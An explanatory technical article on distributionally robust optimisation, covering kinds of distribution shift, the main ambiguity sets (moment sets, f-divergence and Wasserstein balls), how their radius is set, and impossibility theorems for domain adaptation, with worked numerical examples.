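# Distributionally robust optimisation and general distribution shift: why the ambiguity set is hard to specify, and why research has favoured adversarial examples and label shift

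## What is distributionally robust optimisation, and what kinds of shift is it meant for?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a method for making a decision, or training a predictive model, when the probability distribution of the data is uncertain. The user specifies a set of distributions that might govern the data and looks for the model with the lowest expected loss under the worst distribution in that set. The method has its roots in statistics, operations research and control theory. Machine-learning researchers became interested in it because models are often used on data that differ from their training data, which is called distribution shift. For example, a hospital might use a diagnostic model trained on another hospital's patients, or a bank might score this year's applicants with a model fitted to last year's.

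### From average loss to worst-case loss

Supervised learning trains a model to predict labels Y (such as a diagnosis or a loan default) from inputs X (such as an X-ray or a loan application). The training distribution P is the joint distribution of inputs and labels from which the training examples are drawn, and the test distribution Q is the joint distribution of the data the model is used on. A loss function ℓ(θ; x, y) measures the error of a model with parameters θ on a single example. In classification, the loss is often 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The model's expected loss, or risk, is its average loss over a distribution, written E_P[ℓ(θ; X, Y)] for P and E_Q[ℓ(θ; X, Y)] for Q.

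Nobody observes P directly. The learner has n examples from it, and ordinary training picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on those examples:

> minimise over θ: (1/n) · [ℓ(θ; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ; xₙ, yₙ)]

This is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It rests on an assumption that Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, make explicit: the test distribution is the same as the training distribution. DRO drops that assumption and puts a whole set of distributions U in place of the single one:

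> minimise over θ: the maximum, over all Q in U, of E_Q[ℓ(θ; X, Y)]

U is the ambiguity set, which some papers call the uncertainty set. Most often it contains every distribution within a certain distance, called the radius, of a nominal distribution, which is usually the distribution of the training sample.

The formula can be read as a game between a learner and an adversary. The learner chooses a model, and the adversary, who knows the model, then picks the distribution in U on which it does worst. The learner foresees this and so chooses the model with the best worst-case performance. The adversary's problem is the inner maximisation. In their survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) call it "nature's subproblem" and treat it as the feature that separates DRO from older kinds of optimisation, because its unknown is an entire probability distribution.

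"Robust" has another meaning in classical statistics, and Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, attribute the difference to timing. In DRO, the environment changes after the decision, so the learner has reason to be pessimistic. Classical robust statistics deals with training data that already contain outliers or measurement errors, whose effects the statistician tries to undo. The statistician therefore takes an optimistic approach and looks for the most favourable distribution that could plausibly lie behind the contaminated data, so the formula has a second minimum where DRO has a maximum.

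The learner prepares for the worst member of U rather than for an average over its members because an average requires a probability for each candidate distribution, and DRO starts from the premise that nobody has those probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues connect the worst-case rule with the Ellsberg paradox, a well-known finding about human choice. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mix of the two colours, even where the odds on the second may be equal or better. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and one theory they built to accommodate it, maxmin expected utility, has the same form as DRO.

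A small example shows the rule at work. Suppose that 90% of the training data are of type A and 10% of type B, and that there are two models to choose from. Model 1 has an expected loss of 0.1 on type A and 0.5 on type B. Model 2 has 0.15 on A and 0.2 on B. The overall loss of each depends on the share of type B:

| Share of type B | Loss of model 1 | Loss of model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (training data) | 0.140 | 0.155 |
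| 12% | 0.148 | 0.156 |
| 16% | 0.164 | 0.158 |
| 30% | 0.220 | 0.165 |
| 60% | 0.340 | 0.180 |

ERM uses only the first row and selects model 1. Suppose the ambiguity set contains every mixture in which B makes up between 10% and 30% of the data. Both models do worse on B than on A, so the adversary sets B's share to 30% in either case. DRO therefore selects model 2, whose worst-case loss is 0.165, against 0.220 for model 1. If the share stays at 10%, model 2's loss is 0.015 higher than model 1's. The two models have equal loss when B makes up one seventh of the data, about 14%, so DRO would select the same model as ERM if the set allowed B's share to rise only to 13%.

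### Kinds of shift

In the example only the proportions of two types could change. Real changes come in more forms, and the standard way to sort them starts from the two ways of factoring a joint distribution:

> P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

The first product multiplies the frequency of each input by the probability of each label given that input. The second multiplies the frequency of each label by the probability of each input given that label.

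Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays fixed. Suppose a model trained to estimate fall risk on patients mostly in their sixties is used in a clinic whose patients are mostly in their eighties. This is covariate shift if the risk for a person of a given age and health is the same in both groups.

Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays fixed. In an epidemic, for example, more people have influenza, but it produces the same symptoms as before. This shift can also change P(Y|X). Suppose 90% of influenza patients and 10% of other patients have a fever. When 5% of all patients have influenza, a patient with a fever has it with probability 0.32. When 30% have influenza, that probability rises to 0.79. A model trained when influenza is rare will therefore miss cases in an epidemic.

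Conditional shift is a change in P(Y|X), so the same input now calls for a different answer. Many authors call it concept shift, though some papers, such as *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), reserve that name for cases where P(X) stays the same. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, for example, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier on census records from California to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and then applied it in Puerto Rico. Accuracy fell from 81.7% to 71.4%, and their decomposition attributed 89% of the fall to a change in the relation between income and the recorded inputs. When they added the person's command of English as an input, accuracy in Puerto Rico rose to 79.7% and the gap shrank to 2.1 points. Much of the apparent change in that relation therefore came from a missing variable, so whether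 a change counts as conditional shift depends partly on what the data set records.

Subpopulation shift can take the form of any of these three. The data consist of groups, each with its own distribution, and only the shares of the groups change, as with types A and B above. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the example of a speech recognition system that is accurate on average but inaccurate for people with minority accents. One cannot tell from the average how accurate the system will be if those people become a larger share of its users. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures*, point out that minimising average loss does not ensure a low loss in every subpopulation. If the groups are the labels, subpopulation shift is label shift. If the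 group can be identified from the input, and P(Y|X) is stable within each group, it is covariate shift. If the data do not record the group, a change in the shares can appear as conditional shift, which is one way to understand the Puerto Rican case.

A real change can combine several kinds of shift. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, studies a label shift followed by a covariate shift. He describes a shift by the ratio of test probability to training probability for each pair (x, y). For this combination, the ratio is the product of a factor that depends only on x and a factor that depends only on y. Covariate shift is the special case where the y factor is constant, and label shift is the special case where the x factor is constant. Even for this combination, someone who sees the new inputs without their labels cannot in general work out which shift took place, because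 several fit the same inputs. Tasche notes that meaningful prediction of the new labels is not feasible without some assumption about the nature of the shift.

"General" distribution shift means roughly this last situation, an unknown mixture of the kinds above, possibly with inputs that never occurred in training. Unseen inputs are a separate difficulty. Tasche's framework, like most work that reweights training data, requires that whatever has probability zero in training also has probability zero in use, which he calls a rather strong assumption. Without it, some of the definitions fail. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) points out that the usual measure of conditional shift is ill-defined where training and test inputs do not overlap, because a new input has no old relation to the label to compare with the new one. Liu and colleagues encounter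 the same limit and compare the two relations only on inputs that both distributions share.

### From an inventory problem to sets built around data

Histories of DRO usually start with a 1958 paper by Herbert Scarf on how much stock to order before demand is known. The problem is often illustrated with a newspaper seller who must buy the day's papers in the morning and can do nothing with unsold copies at night. If the seller knows the demand distribution, the best order is a quantile of it. Scarf assumed that the seller knows only the mean and variance of demand, and asked which order gives the best expected profit under the worst distribution with that mean and variance.

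Das, Dhara and Natarajan (2018), in *On the heavy-tail behavior of the distributionally robust newsvendor*, set out Scarf's solution in full. Suppose demand has a mean of 50 and a variance of 50, and papers cost a tenth of their selling price. Scarf's formula gives an order of 59.4 copies, while a seller who assumed a normal distribution would order 59.1. If the papers cost only a hundredth of their price, the orders are about 85 and 66. The worst-case distribution behind the order of 59.4 has only two possible values for demand, 47.6 with probability 0.9 and 71.2 with probability 0.1. Nobody expects customers to behave like that, and Das and colleagues quote critics who object that the model puts protection against unrealistic scenarios ahead of protection against likelier ones. They reply that the seller uses the order quantity, not the worst-case distribution, and that the order is sensible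 over a wide range of prices. Both the objection and the reply also apply to machine learning.

Scarf's set is a moment set, which contains all distributions with given values, or bounds, for quantities such as the mean and variance. For decades most work on DRO used moment sets, partly because they often lead to problems that computers can solve. But very different distributions can share the same moments, and Blanchet and colleagues observe that more data does not solve this problem. Even when the estimates of the mean and variance become exact, the set still contains distributions far from the true one.

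In the 2010s researchers therefore turned to sets built around the data. Kuhn and colleagues credit Ben-Tal and co-authors in 2013 and Wang, Glynn and Ye in 2016 with defining the set as all distributions in a neighbourhood of a reference distribution, typically that of the observed sample. The user can shrink the set's radius until only the reference distribution remains, at which point DRO becomes ERM again. Machine learning mostly uses DRO with sets of this kind. The distance measure determines which distributions fall inside the set, and the main measures admit very different ones.

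### Sampling error and real change

The radius serves two purposes, and the formula looks the same for both.

One purpose of distributionally robust optimisation is to guard against sampling error. A model that minimises the average loss on n examples partly fits the peculiarities of those examples, so it will usually do worse on fresh examples from the same distribution. For this purpose, the ambiguity set only needs to be large enough to contain P, the distribution the examples came from, and it can shrink as n grows because the sample resembles P more closely. The other purpose is to guard against a real change in the distribution between training and use. A larger training sample gives a better estimate of the old distribution but no information about how far the new one will be from it, so the set has to stay the same size.

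In the two-type example, suppose nothing will change after training, and the only worry is that the observed 10% share of type B is off because of sampling error. With 100 examples, the standard error of that share is 3 percentage points, and a cautious user might allow for two standard errors, or a true share of up to 16%. At 16% model 2 is slightly better, so DRO selects it. With 10,000 examples, two standard errors allow for a share of only up to 10.6%, and DRO selects model 1, as ERM does. If the worry is instead that the share will really rise to 30% next year, model 2 is the better choice however many training examples there are.

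Duchi and Namkoong explain that their radius ρ shrinks in proportion to 1/n when the goal is good performance on the original distribution, and stays fixed when the goal is robustness to shift. Hu and colleagues make the same distinction between their work and earlier papers that used nearly identical formulas.

Much of the theory of DRO concerns the first purpose. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, review the existing guarantees and find that most require the radius to shrink to zero as the sample grows. In their view, this makes DRO a tool against overfitting rather than a method for sizeable shifts. Work with a fixed radius mostly bounds the worst-case loss over the ambiguity set, not the loss under the specific distribution the model is later used on. Similarly, the chapter on statistical guarantees in the survey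 by Kuhn and colleagues omits, for reasons of space, those that cover a move from one domain to another. Claims that DRO has strong theoretical backing may therefore apply to only one of the two purposes.

### The guarantee and its condition

For real change, the basic guarantee takes one line. Let θ* be the model that DRO selects. If the test distribution Q belongs to U, then

> E_Q[ℓ(θ*; X, Y)] ≤ the maximum, over all Q′ in U, of E_Q′[ℓ(θ*; X, Y)]

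This follows directly, because the largest value over a set is at least as large as the value for any one member. DRO minimises the right-hand side, so, as Duchi and Namkoong add, no other model has a smaller bound of this kind. In the example the bound is 0.165, and it holds for every share of type B from 10% to 30%.

The bound does not guarantee that DRO will beat ERM. If the share of B rises to 12%, the test distribution lies inside the set and the bound holds, but model 1 has the lower loss, 0.148 against 0.156. Duchi and Namkoong say that their own formulation does not guarantee an improvement on ordinary training for shifts other than the worst case. Outside the set, DRO guarantees nothing. At a share of 60%, model 2 has a loss of 0.18, which is above the bound. It still does far better than model 1 there, but the guarantee did not ensure this. If the shares stay the same but the right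 answers for type A change, so that model 2's loss on A doubles to 0.3, its overall loss is 0.29, well above the bound of 0.165. The bound fails because the set contained only changes in the proportions of A and B, and this is a conditional shift.

A larger set guards against larger shifts, but it can also lead to a higher loss if no shift occurs. Suppose we add a third model to the example, with a loss of 0.19 on both types. If the share of B can rise to 30% at most, DRO still chooses model 2. If the set allows any share up to 100%, the worst-case loss of model 2 becomes 0.20, so DRO chooses the third model instead. If the share then stays at 10%, the user's loss is 0.19, whereas ERM would have given 0.14.

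Li and colleagues turn this trade-off into a bound on how far a DRO model's loss on the test distribution can exceed the best attainable there. They work with the Wasserstein distance, roughly the least average cost of moving probability from one distribution to turn it into another. Their bound has three parts:

- a constant times the distance from the test distribution to the nearest member of the ambiguity set
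- a penalty that grows with the radius
- a remainder that does not depend on the radius

The corresponding bound for ERM has no penalty, but its first part contains the full distance between the training and test distributions. In the DRO bound, widening the set reduces the first part, which reaches zero once the set includes the test distribution, but increases the penalty. Choosing the best radius requires knowing roughly how far the test distribution is from the training distribution, and the training sample does not contain that information.

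Duchi and Namkoong call the choice of distance and radius an important open question and offer rules of thumb. One is to split the training data into deliberately dissimilar parts, for instance by label, and use the differences between them as a stand-in for future shifts. This works to the extent that future data differ from the training data in the same way that the parts differ from one another. Li and colleagues assume partial knowledge of the shift, such as its size or direction, before choosing the radius, because they say reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is "generally impossible".

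## Which test distributions do the standard ambiguity sets contain?

The guarantee of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) covers only the distributions in the ambiguity set, so a user has to know what the set contains. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022) describe two extremes in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*. If the set contains only the true distribution, DRO is the same as minimising the true expected loss. If it contains every distribution on the possible data points, the worst case puts all the probability on the point with the highest loss, so DRO minimises the highest loss at any point. Most sets in use fall between these extremes and are moment sets, f-divergence balls or Wasserstein balls.

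A data set of four equally likely costs (0, 1, 2 and 5, with a mean of 2) is enough to show how the ambiguity sets differ. The loss is the cost itself, so the inner maximisation finds the highest mean cost that the ambiguity set allows. In the formulas, z is a data point (in supervised learning, an input together with its label), and ℓ(z) is the current model's loss on it.

### Moment sets

Moment sets, such as Scarf's, fix or bound the expected values of certain functions of the data, such as z or z².

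Suppose the set requires only that the mean cost is 2 and no cost is negative. It then contains a distribution in which the cost is 0 with probability 0.8 and 10 with probability 0.2, even if the data include no cost above 5. But it excludes a rise of 1% in every cost, because the mean would become 2.02. The shape of the distribution is almost unrestricted, but the moments cannot change unless the user replaces their fixed values with ranges. Kuhn and colleagues describe a well-known version by Delage and Ye, in which the mean may lie anywhere in an ellipsoid around the sample mean and the covariance matrix may be at most a fixed multiple of the sample's.

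The adversary has infinitely many distributions to choose from, but a few numbers define the set. This makes it possible to replace the inner maximisation with a dual problem, a minimisation that has the same optimal value under mild conditions. For a set that fixes the mean and the second moment, the dual is to find the cheapest curve that lies on or above the loss everywhere:

> minimise over a, b and c: a + b·E[Z] + c·E[Z²], subject to a + b·z + c·z² ≥ ℓ(z) for every possible z

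The curve has the same expected value under every distribution in the set, and that value is at least as large as the expected loss, so every such curve gives an upper bound. The lowest of these bounds is the worst case. If the mean cost is fixed at 2, the highest mean cost is also 2, so this example uses a different loss, which is 1 for a cost of 10 or more and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is the probability of such a cost. With only the mean known, the best curve is the straight line z/10, whose expected value is 0.2, and the distribution on 0 and 10 with mean 2 attains this bound. If the set also fixes the variance at 3.5, as in the data, the best curve is a parabola and the bound drops to 0.052.

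A moment set built on the pixel means and covariances of a collection of X-rays also contains random noise with the same means and covariances. Constraining higher moments as well would exclude more distributions, but Kuhn and colleagues note that problems with higher moments are generally NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

### f-divergence balls

An f-divergence compares two distributions point by point. Let w(z) be the ratio of the new probability of z to its old probability, that is, the factor by which the weight of z changes. Then

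> D_f(Q, P) = E_P[f(w(Z))]

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, so that a distribution has divergence zero from itself. An f-divergence ball of radius ρ contains every Q with D_f(Q, P) ≤ ρ. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses f(w) = w·log w − w + 1, and the Pearson chi-squared divergence uses f(w) = (w − 1)².

The simplest ball of this kind caps the factor w. If no point's weight may more than double, each of the four costs can have probability at most one half. The adversary gives one half to the cost of 5 and the other half to the cost of 2, so the worst mean is 3.5. This is the average over the worst half of the data, which people in finance call the conditional value at risk. A higher cap would allow a higher mean, but no reweighting can push it above 5, the largest cost in the sample.

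The dual for f-divergences, as Kuhn and colleagues give it, replaces the search over distributions with a search over two numbers:

> minimise over μ and λ ≥ 0: μ + λρ + E_P[λ·f\*((ℓ(Z) − μ)/λ)], where f\*(t) is the maximum over w of t·w − f(w)

Here λ is the penalty per unit of divergence, and μ enforces the constraint that the new probabilities add up to 1. This form holds for balls that contain only reweightings of P. For the cap in the example, it simplifies to minimising μ + 2·E_P[max(ℓ(Z) − μ, 0)], which gives 3.5 at μ = 2.

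For the KL divergence the worst distribution has a simple form, which takes only a few steps to derive. Write pᵢ for the old probabilities, qᵢ for the new ones and ℓᵢ for the losses. With a price λ on divergence, the adversary solves

> maximise over q: Σ qᵢℓᵢ − λ·Σ qᵢ·log(qᵢ/pᵢ), subject to Σ qᵢ = 1

At the maximum, a small transfer of probability from one point to another brings no gain, so ℓᵢ − λ·log(qᵢ/pᵢ) must have the same value for every i. Solving for qᵢ and scaling the result to add up to 1 gives

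> qᵢ = pᵢ·exp(ℓᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ pⱼ·exp(ℓⱼ/λ)

The adversary multiplies the weight of each point by a factor that grows exponentially with its loss. Putting these weights back into the objective and adding λρ for the permitted divergence gives the dual:

> worst-case loss = the minimum over λ > 0 of λρ + λ·log E_P[exp(ℓ(Z)/λ)]

If λ is 1/log 2, or about 1.44, each additional unit of cost doubles the factor. The costs 0, 1, 2 and 5 then have weights proportional to 1, 2, 4 and 32, and their mean is 4.36, which is the worst-case mean for a KL ball of radius 0.74. At a radius of log 4, about 1.39, the ball also contains the distribution that puts all the probability on 5, so the worst-case mean is 5 at this and any larger radius.

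So a KL ball contains shifts that change how often things occur. In the influenza example, the share of patients with influenza rose from 5% to 30%. This multiplies the weight of influenza patients by 6 and that of other patients by 0.74, and the KL divergence between the two distributions is 0.32. A KL ball of radius 0.33 therefore contains the epidemic distribution, but it also contains every other reweighting within that radius, including one that gives more weight to the patients the model handles worst. A reweighting can also change P(Y|X) if the training data contain similar inputs with different labels. If everyone with a certain set of symptoms had the same diagnosis in training, no reweighting can change the diagnosis for those symptoms.

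KL and Pearson chi-squared balls never contain a distribution that gives probability to a point outside the support of P. The ratio w is infinite at such a point, and f grows faster than w, so the divergence is infinite too. If P is the distribution of a sample and the data vary continuously, the true distribution gives the exact points in the sample zero probability. A ball around the sample then doesn't contain even the distribution the sample came from, however large the radius. To describe which shifts the method covers, it makes more sense to consider the ball around the true training distribution, which the ball around the sample only approximates.

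Some f-divergences do allow new points. One is the total variation distance, with f(w) = ½·|w − 1|. *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) describes it as the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other, no matter how far it moves. With a radius of 0.1, the adversary can move a tenth of the probability to any data point, so the worst-case mean cost can grow without limit if costs can. According to Kuhn and colleagues, most work on total variation uses a restricted ball that leaves out new points.

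### Wasserstein balls

The Wasserstein distance depends on how far probability has to move. Kuhn and colleagues compare the two distributions to piles of sand. A transport plan specifies how much sand goes from each place to each other place, and a cost function c(z, z′) gives the price of moving one unit from z′ to z. The distance is the total cost of the cheapest plan:

> W(Q, P) = the minimum over transport plans of E[c(Z, Z′)], where Z′ follows P and Z follows Q

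A Wasserstein ball of radius r contains every distribution whose transport cost from P is at most r. If c is the absolute difference, a radius of 0.5 lets the adversary raise all four costs by 0.5, or raise only the 5 to 7, which moves a quarter of the probability by 2. Either change raises the mean to 2.5. A radius of 10 allows a mean of 12, and a larger radius raises it without limit.

The dual puts a penalty on moving points:

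> worst-case loss = the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of λr + E_P[ the maximum over z of ℓ(z) − λ·c(z, Z′) ]

The adversary can now treat each training point separately. It moves a point at z′ to the z that maximises the loss minus λ times the transport cost from z′ to z. In the example, moving a point by one unit adds 1 to the loss and λ to the penalty. If λ is below 1, the loss grows faster than the penalty however far the point moves, so the formula gives infinity. If λ is 1 or more, no move adds more to the loss than to the penalty, so the formula gives 2 + 0.5·λ, which has its minimum of 2.5 at λ = 1.

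In classification with a loss of 0 or 1, the adversary gains from moving a correctly classified point only if a misclassified input is less than 1/λ away. The adversary therefore moves the points nearest to the model's decision boundary. Limiting how far each point may move, instead of the average distance over all points, leads to adversarial training.

A simpler bound holds for losses without sudden jumps. The worst-case loss is at most the ordinary loss plus r times the steepest slope of the loss function. Kuhn and colleagues report that this bound is exact for logistic regression and many other linear prediction models. In these models, the slope depends on the size of the coefficients, so Wasserstein DRO is the same as ordinary training with a penalty on large coefficients. Statisticians have long used such penalties against overfitting.

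The table compares the original four costs with some changed distributions:

| Changed costs | Mean | KL divergence | Total variation | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 5, half each | 3.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0, 1, 2, 6 | 2.25 | infinite | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 5.5 | 2.5 | infinite | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1, 2, 105 | 27 | infinite | 0.25 | 25 |

A sample with 6 in place of 5 lies outside every KL ball, but it is only 0.25 away in Wasserstein distance. The reweighting in the first row is 0.69 away in KL divergence but lies outside a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.5. So neither kind of ball is simply a more cautious version of the other. KL balls and the other commonly used f-divergence balls contain reweightings of the sample, while Wasserstein balls contain distributions formed by moving its points. To define a Wasserstein ball, someone has to choose how to measure the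 distance that points move.

Researchers who prefer Wasserstein balls often do so because the balls can include distributions with points outside the original support. *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance* (2022) calls this the crucial advantage over f-divergences. *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift* (2024) uses Wasserstein balls because its ambiguity set is the intersection of two balls centred on different estimates of the distribution. These estimates have different supports, so with f-divergences the intersection could be empty. But allowing points outside the support also admits many unrealistic distributions. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) objects that relaxed versions of the Wasserstein set can contain many invalid distributions, which make the resulting model too conservative.

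### Choosing the cost of moving a point

A good cost function assigns low values to likely changes and high values to unlikely ones. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, give an example where such a function is easy to choose. They summarise a photograph by its histogram of grey levels, from 0 to 255, and suppose that the observed version has lost contrast, so that its levels have moved towards the middle. An f-divergence compares only the frequencies at the same level, so it does not reflect that level 100 is close to level 101 and far from level 250. The absolute difference between levels, used as the cost function, reflects this closeness, and sometimes also how likely a camera is to record one level as the other.

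For whole images, the obvious extension is pixel distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences over all pixels. It is a poor guide to the changes that occur when a hospital buys a new scanner. Suppose an X-ray has 224 by 224 pixels and the new scanner makes every pixel 10 levels brighter. The pixel distance between the old and new versions is 2,240, but a radiologist would read both the same way. Changing a patch of 32 by 32 pixels by 70 levels gives the same distance, and could hide a tumour. A Wasserstein ball wide enough to include the new scanner's images therefore also lets the adversary make that patch change in every X-ray.

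Measuring distance by the largest change in any single pixel would separate these two cases, putting them at distances of 10 and 70. But a ball of radius 10 would contain every pattern of changes of up to 10 levels per pixel, and scanners produce hardly any of those patterns. It would also exclude a small change in the patient's position, which can alter pixels at the edge of a bone by far more than 10 levels.

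A move to another hospital usually changes the mix of patients as well. If the new hospital has more elderly patients, this change is only a reweighting, but the adversary has to reproduce it by turning X-rays of young people into X-rays of old people, pixel by pixel.

Speech has the same problem in a more extreme form. Delaying a pure tone of 200 hertz by 2.5 milliseconds, half its period, turns every peak into a trough. Measured sample by sample, the delayed tone is twice as far from the original as silence is, although a listener hears the same tone. Dialects differ in the length and quality of vowels, so two pronunciations of one word can easily be further apart than two different words. Written text has no obvious distance to start from.

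In supervised learning, the cost function applies to pairs of input and label, so the user must also choose the value it assigns to changing a label. If this value is infinite, the adversary can move inputs but must keep their labels. If it is 1 and the radius is 0.1, the adversary can flip up to 10% of the labels. Someone who expects conditional shift may want a finite value, but there is no natural scale for comparing a change to an X-ray with a change to its diagnosis. In all these cases, a good cost function would have to reflect how cameras, hospitals or dialects differ, which is knowledge about the shift itself.

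### Setting the radius

Most theory sets the radius to guard against sampling error. A 2019 version of Rahimian and Mehrotra's survey, *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review*, describes the resulting set as a confidence region, which with high probability contains the distribution that produced the sample.

For Wasserstein balls, the classical result is due to Fournier and Guillin. As Kuhn and colleagues state it, the necessary radius shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d) if the data have d dimensions, with d greater than 2, and extreme values are sufficiently rare. Halving the radius therefore takes 2^d times as much data, which is 1,024 times as much in 10 dimensions. For an X-ray with 224 by 224 pixels, d is 50,176 and the factor has more than 15,000 digits. The rate is slow because a sample in many dimensions leaves large gaps. Transport has to move probability from the sample points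 to everywhere the true distribution puts it, and the typical distance to the nearest sample point shrinks only at this rate. Kuhn and colleagues add that the rate is essentially the best possible.

Several later results avoid this rate by not requiring the ball to contain the true distribution, which is unnecessary if the user only wants a valid bound on the expected loss. If the loss depends only on the mean of the data, the ball only needs to contain some distribution with the right mean, and shifting every sample point by the error in the sample mean produces one. That error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions, so halving the radius takes only four times as much data. Blanchet and various co-authors generalised this idea with the Wasserstein profile function, which gives the shortest distance from the sample to a distribution that has the right value of the quantity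 of interest.

Other results use the structure of the model or the data. A linear model depends only on a weighted sum of its inputs, so the problem is one-dimensional. Kuhn and colleagues cite two papers that obtain the n^(−1/2) rate in this way. They also describe proofs that bound the loss directly, using limits on the model's complexity, and reach the same rate for both Wasserstein and chi-squared balls. *Structured ambiguity sets for distributionally robust optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) assumes that the data consist of independent components with fewer dimensions each. The sample is then used to estimate several lower-dimensional distributions instead of one high-dimensional one, so the set shrinks faster as the sample grows.

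None of these results shows how large a real shift will be, because data-driven methods assume, as Rahimian and Mehrotra note, that the sample comes from the distribution of interest. Suppose a user has 10,000 costs drawn from the distribution in the example. The standard error of their mean is 0.019, so a Wasserstein radius of 0.037 covers two standard errors. If inflation then raises every cost by 1, the distribution moves by 27 times that radius. The old costs would look the same if inflation were about to raise every cost by 3 instead. In a sense, the faster rates make the mismatch worse, because they justify a smaller radius.

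Kuhn and colleagues summarise work by Blanchet and Shapiro on how DRO behaves as the sample size n grows. If the radius shrinks faster than n^(−1/2), DRO behaves like ordinary training. If it shrinks at exactly that rate, DRO adds a correction of about the same size as the sampling error. If it shrinks more slowly, the geometry of the ambiguity set mostly determines the result. A radius meant for a real shift does not shrink at all, so the choice between a KL ball and a Wasserstein ball matters most when the sample provides the least information about which to use.

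### How much mathematical convenience has decided

Namkoong, who helped develop several DRO methods, calls the choice of ambiguity set arbitrary and "primarily driven by mathematical convenience" in his talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*. He says the details are usually left to the modeller, and he recommends basing the set on the shifts that occur in an application.

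Much of the technical literature supports him. Users of moment sets mostly constrain only means and covariances, because computations with higher moments become hard. The common f-divergences reduce the inner maximisation to a search over one or two numbers. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust System Level Synthesis* (2024), a control engineering paper, attributes the popularity of the Wasserstein distance to its ability to handle distributions with any support, including finite samples, which makes it computationally tractable.

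The available software has the same effect. *DRO* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a library with 14 versions of the method, most of which differ in the distance that defines the set. The library solves the problem exactly for linear and kernel models. For neural networks and tree-based models, it offers only approximate methods, and only for the classical Wasserstein and f-divergence sets. On 10,000 examples, the library's accelerated code took about 2 seconds for a KL ball and 141 seconds for a version of the Wasserstein ball that tolerates outliers. Without the acceleration, this Wasserstein version took almost three hours.

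Researchers also had reasons other than convenience. They moved to Wasserstein balls partly to fix two real defects of f-divergences, which restrict the support and ignore how close points are to each other, even though the computations are often harder. But these fixes address faults in the distance, and none of them starts from a particular change in the world. *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022) gives an example of such a change, in which one recorded variable comes to depend differently on the label and on another variable while the other relations stay the same. This change alters both P(X) and P(Y|X), so it is neither a pure covariate shift nor a pure conditional shift. A wide enough ball of joint distributions may well contain it, but the same ball also contains changes to all the relations that stayed fixed.

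## What goes wrong when the ambiguity set is made wide enough for any shift?

A user who cannot tell which shift will occur might make the ambiguity set large enough to contain them all. Suppose a classifier has to choose between two labels, and the set contains both the training distribution P and a copy of P with every label reversed. A classifier with an error rate of e under P has an error rate of 1 − e under the reversed copy, because its right and wrong predictions swap. Its worst-case error rate is therefore at least one half. Tossing a fair coin for each input gives an error rate of exactly one half under every distribution in the set. No classifier has a lower worst-case error rate than this, so DRO never favours a model that uses the input over one that guesses at random.

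An ambiguity set can be too wide to be useful even if it doesn't allow every label to be reversed. Suppose an adversary can flip up to a share r of the labels. If a classifier has training error e, its worst-case error is e + r, because the adversary flips labels that the classifier gets right and each flip adds an error. A classifier with a training error of 5% is no better than a coin flip in the worst case once r reaches 45%.

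An ambiguity set wide enough for any shift includes a hospital where every diagnosis is the opposite of the usual one. Nobody expects to find such a hospital, but the user can exclude it only by assuming something about how the new labels relate to the old ones, which the training sample cannot confirm.

### Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved results of this kind for learners that have more information than DRO normally uses. In domain adaptation, the learner has labelled examples from the training distribution and also unlabelled inputs from the test distribution. They considered three assumptions:

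- P(Y|X) is the same in training and test (covariate shift).
- The two input distributions are close, in the sense that they give similar probability to every region where two classifiers in the model class can disagree.
- Some classifier in the model class has a low error on both distributions.

Earlier work had shown that closeness and a good common classifier are enough together. Ben-David and colleagues showed that covariate shift cannot replace either one. If the learner has only covariate shift and one of the other two assumptions, for any algorithm and any sample sizes some labelling of the test inputs satisfies both assumptions and gives the learner an error of at least one half, with probability at least one half. The theorems put mild conditions on the model class. One requires it to be much less flexible than the number of possible inputs would allow, and the other requires it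 to act like a family of thresholds on part of the input space.

The proof applies the flipped-label argument to evenly spaced points on a line, numbered in order. The odd points are the training inputs, all with label 0, and the even points are the test inputs. If the spacing is fine enough, every interval contains nearly the same share of the training points as of the test points, so the two input distributions are close. No point belongs to both sets, so covariate shift holds automatically. The even points could all have label 1 or all have label 0. The learner gets the same data in both cases, so the error rates of any classifier it produces add up to 1 across the two cases.

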